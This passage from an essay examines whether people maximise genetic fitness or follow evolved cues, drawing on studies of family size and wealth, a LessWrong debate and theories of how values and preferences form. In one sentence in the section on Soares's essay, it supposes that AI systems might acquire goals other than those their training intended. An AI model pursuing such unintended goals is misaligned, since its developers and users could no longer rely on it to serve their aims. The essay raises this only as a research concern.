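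The beetle case is also a problem for the content reading, on which percepts represent fitness value. The beetle's percept is wrong about the bottle whether it means "female" or "worth mating with". A beetle trying to mate with a bottle is neither seeing the truth nor producing offspring, though Hoffman writes that "Perception is not about seeing truth, it's about having kids". Its behaviour makes sense only as a response to cues that used to go with having offspring.

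### Courting on an empty stomach

Suppose someone is walking with an attractive new acquaintance and realises they haven't eaten since breakfast. Their hunger makes them prefer a sandwich to an apple, and their romantic interest makes them prefer staying to going home. Neither desire determines whether the sandwich is worth cutting the walk short.

Keramati and Gutkin's model can handle some conflicts because it combines all bodily gaps in one formula. If the animal in the earlier example is three units short of both food and water, a portion of food reduces its drive from √162 to √97. The reward is about 2.9 instead of 5, so thirst has made food less rewarding. They cite evidence that real drives interfere with one another in this way, including evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

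But the answer depends on the units. With gaps of 3 for both food and water, a portion of food and a drink are equally rewarding. If we measure energy in units half as large, the food gap becomes 6 and each portion closes 2 of it. The reward is then about 19 for eating and about 0.9 for drinking, although nothing in the animal's body has changed. The formula therefore needs an exchange rate between energy and water, and neither hunger nor thirst provides one. The problem is worse for courtship, because there is no obvious set point for partners and so no gap to put into the formula.

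Fitness could provide a common scale for comparing eating with courting. Suppose a meal raises a hungry animal's chance of surviving the winter by 2 percentage points, and a survivor can expect three more offspring. Eating is then worth 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 offspring. If courting has a 5% chance of producing one extra offspring, it is worth 0.05, so the animal should eat. After that meal, another might add only half a percentage point, worth 0.015 offspring, so the animal should court.

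No animal makes this calculation, but selection could have produced a mechanism that leads to similar choices. The brain might convert both desires to a common scale, as some theorists think, or it might follow a simple rule, such as "court unless hunger passes a certain level". With such a rule, the animal would never have to compare a meal with a mate, but something other than hunger would still have to set the level at which hunger takes priority. That level also differs between species. Pacific salmon, which breed only once, stop eating on their way upstream.

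## Whether people behave as fitness maximisers

The desires for food and partners could have led our ancestors to roughly the choices that left them the most descendants. Looking at what people do when their surroundings change helps show whether they pursue fitness itself, as the motive reading holds. Suppose a couple's income doubles in a country where almost every child survives. Fitness maximisers would use the money to leave more descendants. Adaptation-executers would keep following the cues that used to go with reproduction, so they might buy a bigger house and send the two children they already have to a better school.

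Fitness maximisers might have fewer children than they could, because ten neglected children may produce fewer grandchildren than four well-fed ones. *Offspring* (2003) therefore states the prediction in terms of long-term descendants, which researchers can estimate by counting the children who survive to reproduce or the members of later generations. A small family is evidence against maximising only if a larger one would have led to more long-term descendants.

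### Where the two views came from

In the 1980s many researchers who applied evolutionary theory to human behaviour expected people to maximise their fitness. Symons (1990) quotes several of them in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*. Crook and Crook, who studied Tibetan marriages in which one woman has several husbands, wrote that the central Darwinian prediction is that people try "consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success". Robin Dunbar suggested that different social systems could all come from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances.

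Symons replied that no brain could work by such a rule, just as no chess program could consist only of the instruction "win". This claim is too strong, because in the economic models of desire an agent that understood the world well enough would do best by valuing offspring alone. But his argument requires only that human brains don't work this way.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that an organism's design reflects only past conditions. Its behaviour is adaptive today either by coincidence or because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to that design. They think people too readily assume that organisms share the "goal" of evolution. Yudkowsky later brought their view to a wider audience in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which compares an organism to a Phillips screwdriver. The tool was designed to turn screws, but it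 won't change shape to fit a flat-head one. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people now do whatever would have raised their ancestors' fitness, because nobody chooses by asking what would have raised it and much of what people do has no ancestral equivalent.

This second view is compatible with people usually behaving in ways that increase their fitness. Symons points out that people who jump out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, although nobody evolved to avoid trucks. The two views make different predictions only where the old cues no longer indicate what increases fitness today.

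### Wealth and children in small-scale societies

That makes small-scale societies a weak test of whether people maximise fitness. On the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, which had 446 inhabitants when Turke and Betzig (1985) took a census, people valued wealth and status and sought them whenever they could. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) reviews earlier work and reports that wealthier and higher-status men tend to have more children in a range of pre-industrial societies. A fitness maximiser would seek wealth if it led to children, but someone who simply liked wealth, having inherited that liking from successful ancestors, would seek it too.

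Smaller families may sometimes have led to more grandchildren in such societies. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They report evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children reproduced. Goodman and colleagues describe some evidence that family sizes in traditional societies are close to the size that maximises fitness, but they also cite work to the contrary.

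New temptations can help distinguish the two views, even among hunter-gatherers. Symons describes the Efe of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day with a supply that lasted twelve hours. Smoking damaged their health. The men who smoked also had fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to obtain wives. It is hard to see how smoking could maximise anyone's fitness, but easy to explain it if the drugs act on brain systems that evolved before the Efe had access to them.

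### Albuquerque and Uppsala

Industrial societies provide a better test, because people there have become much richer while having fewer children. According to the United Nations' 2024 estimates, the world average is about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. These figures can't show whether having a small family leaves people with fewer descendants, so researchers have to follow families across generations.

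Kaplan and Lancaster studied men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and found that those who grew up in small families did not achieve greater fitness than those from large ones. Goodman and colleagues count this study among several in which smaller families were associated with more education or wealth for the children, but not with better survival or more grandchildren. They criticise its sample as potentially biased, though Kaplan and Lancaster call it representative.

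Goodman and colleagues' own study is larger and covers more generations. They traced 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, along with all their registered descendants up to 2009. On average, the cohort members came from families with 3.2 children and had 1.7 children themselves. The table compares those from families of seven or more children with those from families of one or two, after adjusting for their parents' social class and several other factors.

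| Outcome for people from large families | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| School marks | −0.33 |
| Entering university | −0.96 |
| Family income | −0.21 |
| Number of children | +0.05 |
| Number of grandchildren | +0.11 |
| Estimated long-term fitness | +0.12 |

The last measure adds up the children that each living descendant can still expect to have, weighted by relatedness. For example, a granddaughter who can expect 1.6 more children adds ¼ × 1.6 = 0.4. The difference in number of children could be due to chance, but the differences in the last two measures probably are not. Children from large families were more likely to die young, but this did not leave the group with fewer descendants.

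Children from small families got more schooling and earned more, but their parents did not have more grandchildren. The advantages in schooling and income persisted, though more weakly, among the cohort members' children and grandchildren, and were greatest in families that already had a high social position.

Goodman and colleagues also looked for the number of children that gave cohort members the most grandchildren. The number of grandchildren kept rising with family size in an almost straight line, even for the largest families. If a moderate number of children were best, it would have risen and then fallen. This doesn't prove that any particular couple with two children would have had more grandchildren by having four, because people with large families may have been healthier or differed in other ways. But having twice as many children fails to produce more grandchildren only if each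 child then has half as many children or fewer, and nothing close to that appears in the data.

### Replies from behavioural ecology

Human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects reproduction in different environments, have responded to low fertility in several ways. One is that the benefits of a small family come in later generations. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* lists theoretical models of whether low fertility could raise fitness in the long run. Suppose one couple has two children and another has four, and in every generation the first couple's richer descendants have *r* times as many children each as the second couple's. To overtake the larger family in grandchildren, *r* must be above 2. To overtake it in great-great-grandchildren, *r* only has to be above the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, so a fairly small advantage would be enough if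 it lasted.

In the Uppsala cohort, people whose parents had a high social position had more children than others, especially the men, because many poorer men had none. But their children had no more children than other people's did, and their grandchildren had fewer by 2009. The grandchildren had fewer mostly because these families had children later and many of the grandchildren were still young. Even so, there was no sign that the advantage grew over the generations.

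The delayed benefit could still appear in a catastrophe. If wealthy families survive a famine that wipes out poor ones, wealth could raise a family's long-run growth without adding grandchildren in good years, much as the steady lineage in an earlier example overtook the risky one. Sweden had no famine and stayed out of both world wars during the years of the study, so the study could not test this. But nobody has shown that such catastrophes are common enough to make up for having fewer children.

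A more convincing response is that status used to lead to descendants. In *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) argue that because hunting and gathering take many years to learn, parents evolved to invest more in each child when learning brought greater benefits. Among foragers, all wealth was food, so mothers in wealthier families were better nourished and could conceive again sooner. Money does not affect ovulation in this way. Modern labour markets also reward education so well that parents keep investing in their own and their children's training and put off having more children.

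On this account, people still respond to the old signs that investment is worthwhile, but the response no longer produces the most descendants. Kaplan and colleagues say that they are explaining why people don't maximise fitness. They also admit that their statistical tests are not definitive, partly because they ran some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

They add that many educated people have fewer children than they want, because they start late and fertility declines with age. This qualifies Symons's argument that most people deliberately have far fewer children than they know they could. Symons says they know this because they have met couples with ordinary incomes and very large families, and that few want to copy them. Symons is probably right about most people, but a couple who wanted three children and could only have one didn't choose to leave fewer descendants.

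### Has selection had enough time?

The third reply is that contraception is too new for selection to have adjusted people's desires to it. This is true, and it explains why a liking for sex no longer guarantees children. Shoshannah Tekofsky, in a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, expects the descendants of people who wanted children regardless of their sex drive to predominate within a few generations.

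How soon this could happen depends mostly on inheritance. Suppose 5% of people strongly want children and have three each, while everyone else has 1.5. If all children took after their parents in this, the first group's share would reach 30% after three generations and 63% after five. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago. But if only half of the first group's children inherited the desire, and nobody else's did, its members would average 1.5 such children and the group's share would not grow.

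Actual family size runs in families, but not very strongly. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that French people from larger families still have more children. But after controls for social and economic factors, the link was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for the generation born in the late 1920s. Upbringing as well as genes can produce such a link, so we can't reliably infer from it how fast selection acts.

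The prediction that people *will* want more children implies that they now have fewer than would maximise their fitness. Even those future people might be adaptation-executers whose strongest desire happened to be for children, rather than fitness maximisers. A new technology could then let them satisfy that desire, too, without increasing their fitness.

### The dispute over Soares's essay

Tekofsky was replying to Nate Soares (2022), whose *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* started a long argument on the forum LessWrong. Soares used people as an analogy for AI systems, which might also end up with goals other than those their training was meant to produce.

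Soares asks readers to imagine being offered a trade in which they lose their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and gain a mechanism that serves their fitness better. The offer also compensates for any resulting loss of attractiveness to partners. Most people would presumably refuse, for reasons unrelated to how many grandchildren they would have. Soares also asks whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children lived on in silicon, without genomes. These cases separate love for one's children from concern for one's genes well, but they rely on what people imagine they would feel.

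Other participants proposed tests based on what people do. Sperm banks pay donors, but men who wanted to maximise their fitness should be willing to pay to donate. Martin Randall points out that banks accept only 1–10% of applicants and that regular donation makes it harder to find a partner, which weakens the argument somewhat. But if accepted donors had ten children on average, an applicant with a 5% chance of acceptance could still expect half a child on average, a large gain in fitness for filling in a form and giving a sample. Ben Pace adds that a woman could have 50 to 100 children if other women carried her eggs, and hardly anyone seems interested.

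Tekofsky replies that a woman who tried this would face severe social condemnation, which might also harm her children's prospects. Tekofsky also knows people who base all their major decisions on the number and quality of their children, and suggests that others delay having children to find a better partner or provide a better home. Rob Bensinger asks whether happier and richer children really have more offspring, and whether parents would be tempted to raise many poor children if they didn't. The Uppsala study partly answers the first question, since high social position was associated with more children for only one generation.

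Much of the disagreement is about what counts as maximising. Tekofsky argues that someone who knows the best action but is too frightened to take it can still be an optimiser, because fear limits the available options. But if every unwanted feeling counts as a limit, no behaviour could refute the claim. Tekofsky made the case at greater length in *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, but later withdrew it after becoming unsure what an optimiser is. A reply to that essay proposes a clearer standard, that a real maximiser would keep searching for new ways to increase fitness. People mostly don't, although they will take an obvious opportunity to protect a child or have another.

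Kaj Sotala makes a different objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. People still want to have sex, have children and look after them, so they are largely pursuing what selection made them pursue. Sotala also concludes that people have always weighed children against other things. Among the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed or abandoned about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to want fewer of them than farmers, who can put them to work.

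Sotala is right that contraception didn't create this weighing, but the weighing now affects fitness differently. A forager who can't carry two small children through dangerous country may lose both, so having fewer children can mean that more survive. In Uppsala, having fewer children meant better school marks. In the discussion below the essay, Sotala accepts that old drives can now have very different effects on fitness, and objects only to the claim that people's behaviour has lost all connection with what selection favoured.

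The stronger claim does look false. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 78% of people had children or wanted them, but wanting children is not the same as maximising fitness. A couple who want two children, have them and stop have satisfied a desire that selection favoured. Fitness maximisers would also consider whether a third child would lead to more grandchildren, and in Uppsala it usually did.

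## Rival accounts of what human utility functions look like

People who don't maximise fitness might maximise something else. Suppose someone who hasn't eaten since breakfast can either cook dinner or go for an evening walk with a person they find attractive, but not both. Their choice might follow from a single ranking of everything they could do, or there might be no such ranking. Theorists disagree about this and about where people's values come from.

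### What a single ranking requires

One utility function can describe a person's choices only if those choices are consistent. Preferences have to be *complete*, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. They also have to be *transitive*, so someone who prefers dinner to a walk and a walk to an early night must prefer dinner to an early night. When the options include gambles, preferences have to meet two more conditions. *Independence* means that adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options doesn't reverse the preference. *Continuity* means that nothing has absolute priority over everything else.

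Someone who put food before romance in all circumstances would violate continuity. They would like dinner with the attractive person best, dinner alone less, and the walk without dinner least. But they would refuse to give up dinner alone for a gamble on dinner together, however small the risk of ending up with no dinner. No numbers fit these preferences, because the number for dinner alone would have to be below the number for dinner together but above every weighted average of the numbers for dinner together and the walk, and those averages can come arbitrarily close to the number for dinner together.

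Some choices that look inconsistent can still fit a utility function. Readers of Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) discuss someone who prefers Alaska when in Boston, Boston when in California, and California when in Alaska. This person would travel in circles forever, but a utility function can describe them if it includes their current location. Similarly, someone who wants dinner at seven and company at nine isn't inconsistent, because they are less hungry by nine.

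### Fitness behind the scenes

On one account, people's behaviour maximises fitness, and their feelings are a proxy for it. In an earlier example, a hungry animal's first meal was worth 0.06 expected offspring and courting 0.05. If the strengths of hunger and attraction followed these values, the hungry person would cook tonight and go for the walk another time.

The best evidence that desires are related to fitness comes from other animals. Spurrett notes that some forage with extraordinary efficiency, which would be surprising if what they wanted had little to do with fitness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* adds that selection eliminates organisms that systematically make bad choices.

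Contraception is the main difficulty for this account, because it removes the chance of offspring without making sex less appealing. If attraction only tracks what raised fitness in the past, people are adaptation-executers rather than fitness maximisers.

### One scale for food and faces

Neuroeconomists, who combine economics with brain research, often hold that the brain converts all goods to a common currency. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines this as a single continuous scale of how good or bad each option is expected to be. The scale must measure how much better one option is than another, not only which is better. If a hungry person values a walk at 7 and dinner at 5, they will go for the walk, but a few more hours without food might raise the value of dinner to 8.

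According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, consistent choice mathematically requires a common scale of value. A theorist can use such a scale to describe people's choices even if the brain doesn't contain one. Brain scans are better evidence that it does. Activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex increases with the expected value of what people are offered. The same areas respond to food, money and attractive faces, and their activity predicts which of these goods people will choose.

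Spurrett describes experiments in which monkeys earned juice by looking at one of two targets. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, the activity of the neurons controlling each movement varied with the amount of juice they could expect from that movement. Klein, Deaner and Platt later found that such neurons reflected the value of both drinks and social rewards, so the monkeys' situation was a little like the choice between dinner and the walk.

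However, a brain area could respond to both food and faces without putting them on a common scale of value. According to *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, some of the strongest evidence for a common scale comes from studies that used only rewards, and better rewards also attract more attention and cause more arousal. The activity might therefore reflect how important something is rather than how good it is. Punishments can help separate these explanations, because a painful shock is important but bad.

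Another objection is that some learning methods don't seem to need values when choosing. In a policy-gradient method, a learner starts with arbitrary probabilities for its actions and gradually raises the probability of those that lead to more reward. Someone who learned rock-paper-scissors this way would end up playing each move a third of the time. Hayden and Niv, whose criticisms Sripada answers, point out that these probabilities are tendencies to act and don't indicate how good each move is.

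Sripada replies that the learner still needed a single scale of reward to adjust the probabilities. This seems right, but it weakens the original claim. If the hungry person always cooks at seven out of habit, a common currency may have shaped the habit, but the person doesn't need to compare dinner with the walk tonight.

### What preferences are for

Spurrett explains why a brain might need a scale of this kind. An animal has only one body, so doing one thing usually means not doing another. Each action also has several kinds of drawback, such as energy use, lost time and danger, and several kinds of benefit. Spurrett argues that preferences exist to help the animal select actions efficiently, by representing what each available action is worth given the animal's present needs.

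The scale can't be calories, because an animal sometimes needs water or time more. Even when shopping for food, people who aren't poor are more likely to be short of time than of money. Preferences must therefore depend on a quantity more abstract than any of the goods being compared.

Some choices don't need such a quantity. Sea slugs eat almost anything and would eat their own eggs, but while laying them they release a hormone that suppresses eating, so they don't have to represent the eggs as a bad meal. A person who followed a similar rule and always ate when hungry would give up a wonderful evening for a small snack.

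Spurrett expects preferences to evolve only when their benefits outweigh the resources needed to build and run them, and expects the result to be patchy. An animal might rank foods in detail but switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passes some threshold. Spurrett writes mainly about other animals, but this seems the most plausible version of the common-currency account for people too. A hungry person may easily rank ten dishes, or ten possible partners, and still have only a crude way of comparing a dish with a partner.

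### Drives without a sum

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen denies that the brain ever adds everything up. Heylighen borrows Donald Campbell's idea of "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Selectors that evolved later tend to work further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull away from thorns, while sight and imagination let it avoid the bush altogether.

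On this account, hunger and attraction are separate selectors with different criteria, and a person resolves conflicts between them through something like a discussion in conscious thought. Heylighen's main argument is that nobody could compute a complete utility function, because the things people care about interact in too many ways. That rules out a perfect utility function, but a brain could still add up rough estimates. Feeling torn between two options also fits the account of separate selectors, although two options with nearly equal values on a single scale might feel much the same.

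Competing drives can easily lead to choices that no utility function describes. Suppose the hungry person is also tired and has a third option, a party downstairs with some single people but no food. Cooking dinner requires a short trip to the shop. The walk is long, but the other person will bring a sandwich to share. The table shows how strongly each drive favours each option.

| | Hunger | Attraction | Tiredness | Total |
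|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Walk | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Party | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

If the person adds up the numbers, they will prefer the walk to dinner and dinner to the party, which is consistent. But suppose the brain doesn't add them up, and the person instead chooses whichever option scores higher on two of the three drives. Dinner beats the walk on hunger and tiredness, the walk beats the party on hunger and attraction, and the party beats dinner on attraction and tiredness.

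These preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity and no utility function can represent them. If the person would pay a euro for each improvement, they could switch from dinner to the party, then to the walk, then back to dinner, and end up three euros poorer.

Each drive ranks the options consistently. The cycle appears because voting uses only these rankings, not how strongly each drive favours each option. Adding up the strengths avoids cycles but requires an exchange rate between drives, which was also the problem with combining food and water in the model of homeostatic reward.

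Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no universal exchange rate between values and compare options only in terms of a "covering value" that suits the context. Suppose a university must choose between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown think that no higher value determines whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching.

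If people have only rankings to go on, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to them. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules for combining rankings of three or more options. He set two reasonable requirements: the rule respects unanimous preferences, and it compares any two options without regard to the others. He showed that any such rule either always follows the same single ranking or sometimes gives an inconsistent result. The hungry person would have to obey hunger every time or be inconsistent in some situations.

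But most universities would surely accept a slightly lower h-index for a much better teacher, which suggests that people can make at least rough trade-offs. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, but argue that many puzzling choices make more sense without one.

The hardest problem for Heylighen's account is that the hungry person still ends up doing one thing. If the strength of each concern affects the outcome of the inner discussion, the process comes close to using a common scale. Otherwise, it should often lead to cycles like the one above. Heylighen doesn't describe the discussion in enough detail to tell which happens.

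### Values learned from a few rewards

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, holds that people learn most of their values from a few simple innate rewards. Hunger is innate, for example, but people have to learn to like a particular café or a friend's jokes. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The brain credits the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, which then gain more influence in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard.

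Which shards are active depends on the context. The smell of a neighbour's cooking might make the hungry person want to stay in, while a message from the other person might make them want to go out. Past experience also matters, so after several bad dates they might choose dinner even if they are more attracted than hungry.

The theory fits the evidence that brains learn from reward, and it easily explains why people's tastes are so specific and vary so much. Pope and Turner also argue that it would be hard for genes to specify abstract values directly. Genes can build a tongue that responds to sugar, but each brain has to learn a concept like death, and genes can't determine in advance which neurons will represent it.

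Critics object that natural selection can work without information about where the brain stores a concept, because it only has to preserve genetic variants that lead to fitter behaviour, just as it preserved variants that led to better spines and eyes. They also cite twin studies, which find that genes account for a substantial part of the differences in people's political values, religious values and preferences in partners.

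Pope replies that the theory is about *how* genes influence values, not how much. People with different innate rewards could learn different values even if they grew up in the same family. This makes shard theory compatible with the twin studies, but it also makes the theory's predictions depend heavily on what the innate rewards are, and the theory doesn't fully list them.

Romantic desire is a hard case for the theory. Many teenagers want a partner before they have ever had one, so they can't have learned this desire from the rewards of having a partner. Innate rewards may change at puberty, making daydreams about a partner rewarding. But if the theory has to add a new innate reward for each important desire, it will closely resemble the accounts in which those desires evolved.

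### The evening as expected and as experienced

How much the hungry person wants to go for the walk may differ from how much they will enjoy it. Psychologists call the value that guides a choice "decision utility" and the satisfaction that follows it "experienced utility". Schkade and Kahneman found in 1998 that people who imagine living in California expect to be happier there, mostly because of the weather, but that Californians are no happier than anyone else. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, suggest that natural selection could have favoured mistakes like this.

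Their explanation starts from two limits. Feelings can only be so strong, and people can't reliably choose between options that feel almost equally good. Neurons in the brain's pleasure centres stop responding more strongly once stimulation reaches a certain level, which is some evidence for the first limit. Feelings should change most sharply among the outcomes a person is likely to face, because this makes the best use of their limited range. The likely outcomes change after each choice, so feelings should adjust.

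In the simplest version of their model, utility is 0 below a certain level of fitness and 1 above it. Suppose the hungry person goes for the walk and then decides how to spend the rest of the evening. If they choose well, each of these two parts of the evening adds 5 units of fitness on average, so before the walk the threshold for the whole evening is 10. After the walk, it is whatever the walk added plus 5.

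| Walk | Rest of evening | Total | Decision utility | New threshold | Experienced utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

An evening that starts wonderfully and ends a little below average is therefore disappointing, even though the person would have been very happy beforehand to get that total. One that starts badly and ends fairly well is satisfying, despite its lower total.

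The model works only if people don't foresee the adjustment. Suppose the rest of the evening adds the same amount on average whether the person starts by cooking dinner or going for the walk. They then have an even chance of being satisfied either way. If they knew this and cared only about how they would eventually feel, they would have no reason to choose carefully between the two.

This shows that a gap between decision and experienced utility could be useful, but not that it evolved for this reason. People may expect too much of California simply because the question reminds them of sunshine. The model also leaves open what makes the evening valuable to the hungry person. In the model, utility depends on fitness, but Robson and Samuelson accept that selection actually rewards intermediate targets, such as being well fed and having affectionate company.

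### Preferences made on the spot

So far, the hungry person has had a preference at the moment of choice, even if it poorly predicted what they would enjoy. Some psychologists think that people often construct their preferences only when someone asks for them. Experiments since the early 1970s have found that many people choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but ask for more money to give up the second bet, which implies the opposite preference.

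Walasek and Brown would expect preference reversals if different questions bring different covering values to mind. The hungry person may think about how lonely they have been when asked what they would rather do tonight, and choose the walk. If asked what each option is worth in money, they may think of restaurant prices and put a higher value on dinner.

Sripada accepts that people are inconsistent but still defends the common currency. Inconsistency rules out a single fixed utility function that merely summarises choices, but not a common currency in the form of a value signal in the brain, which can change with the context. Spurrett suggests that this signal changes because neurons tend to encode amounts relative to other amounts, so adding a poor option can make two better ones seem more alike.

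People are also limited in what they can construct. After two days without food, the hungry person would probably choose dinner however someone phrased the question. The account is more convincing when options are unfamiliar or close in value. Walasek and Brown also set gambles aside because gambles may not represent everyday choices, so reversals between gambles give limited support to their claims about choosing flats, cameras and jobs.

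### What perception would have to preserve

In Dalla Riva's model, an animal's percepts should separate two states of the world if the animal may face a task in which those states have different payoffs. The accounts disagree about what determines these payoffs, so they also differ on which states percepts should separate.

| Account | Differences that perception should preserve |
|---|---|
| Fitness is maximised | Those that affected how many offspring people's ancestors could expect |
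| Common currency | Those needed to calculate each option's value and to update it as needs change |
| Competing drives | Those that matter to at least one drive, even if they wouldn't change a total |
| Learned values | Those that might come to predict reward during a person's life |
| Decision and experienced utility | Those between likely outcomes, especially close to the current threshold |
| Constructed preferences | Those that might matter for questions the person hasn't yet considered |

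Even if the brain eventually values everything in a common currency, the senses have to distinguish food from people, because two things that are worth the same now can differ in value once needs change, as with the frog's pools. So a common currency doesn't by itself support the content reading, in which the brain simply perceives how much everything is worth.

Competing drives may need less precise percepts. If hunger only has to rank two plates of food, a person needs to see which is larger, but not by how much. Heylighen also counts the senses among the vicarious selectors. A bitter taste makes an animal reject a berry without further calculation, so bitterness is more likely than most percepts to mean simply "bad".

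If people learn or construct their values, their senses have to be more general. A child can't know which of the people around them will become a close friend, so they need to be able to tell faces apart before it matters. Selection could favour this ability if it was often useful to people's ancestors.

The table also assumes that people care about the world and not only about their own experiences. De Blanc discusses an argument that people can value only states of mind, because the outside world can affect their decisions only through their minds. De Blanc replies that when people imagine a possible future, they can judge anything in it, including whether other people are well, and not just how they themselves would feel.

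A reader of the essay imagines that a friend is dying and you have two pills. One would save him but make you believe he had died. The other would let him die but make you believe he was healthy and living far away. The reader expects people to save the friend. Anyone who would do so has a reason to want accurate perception even when an illusion would be more pleasant. If the hungry person goes for the walk, they will probably want to know whether the other person likes them, not just feel liked.
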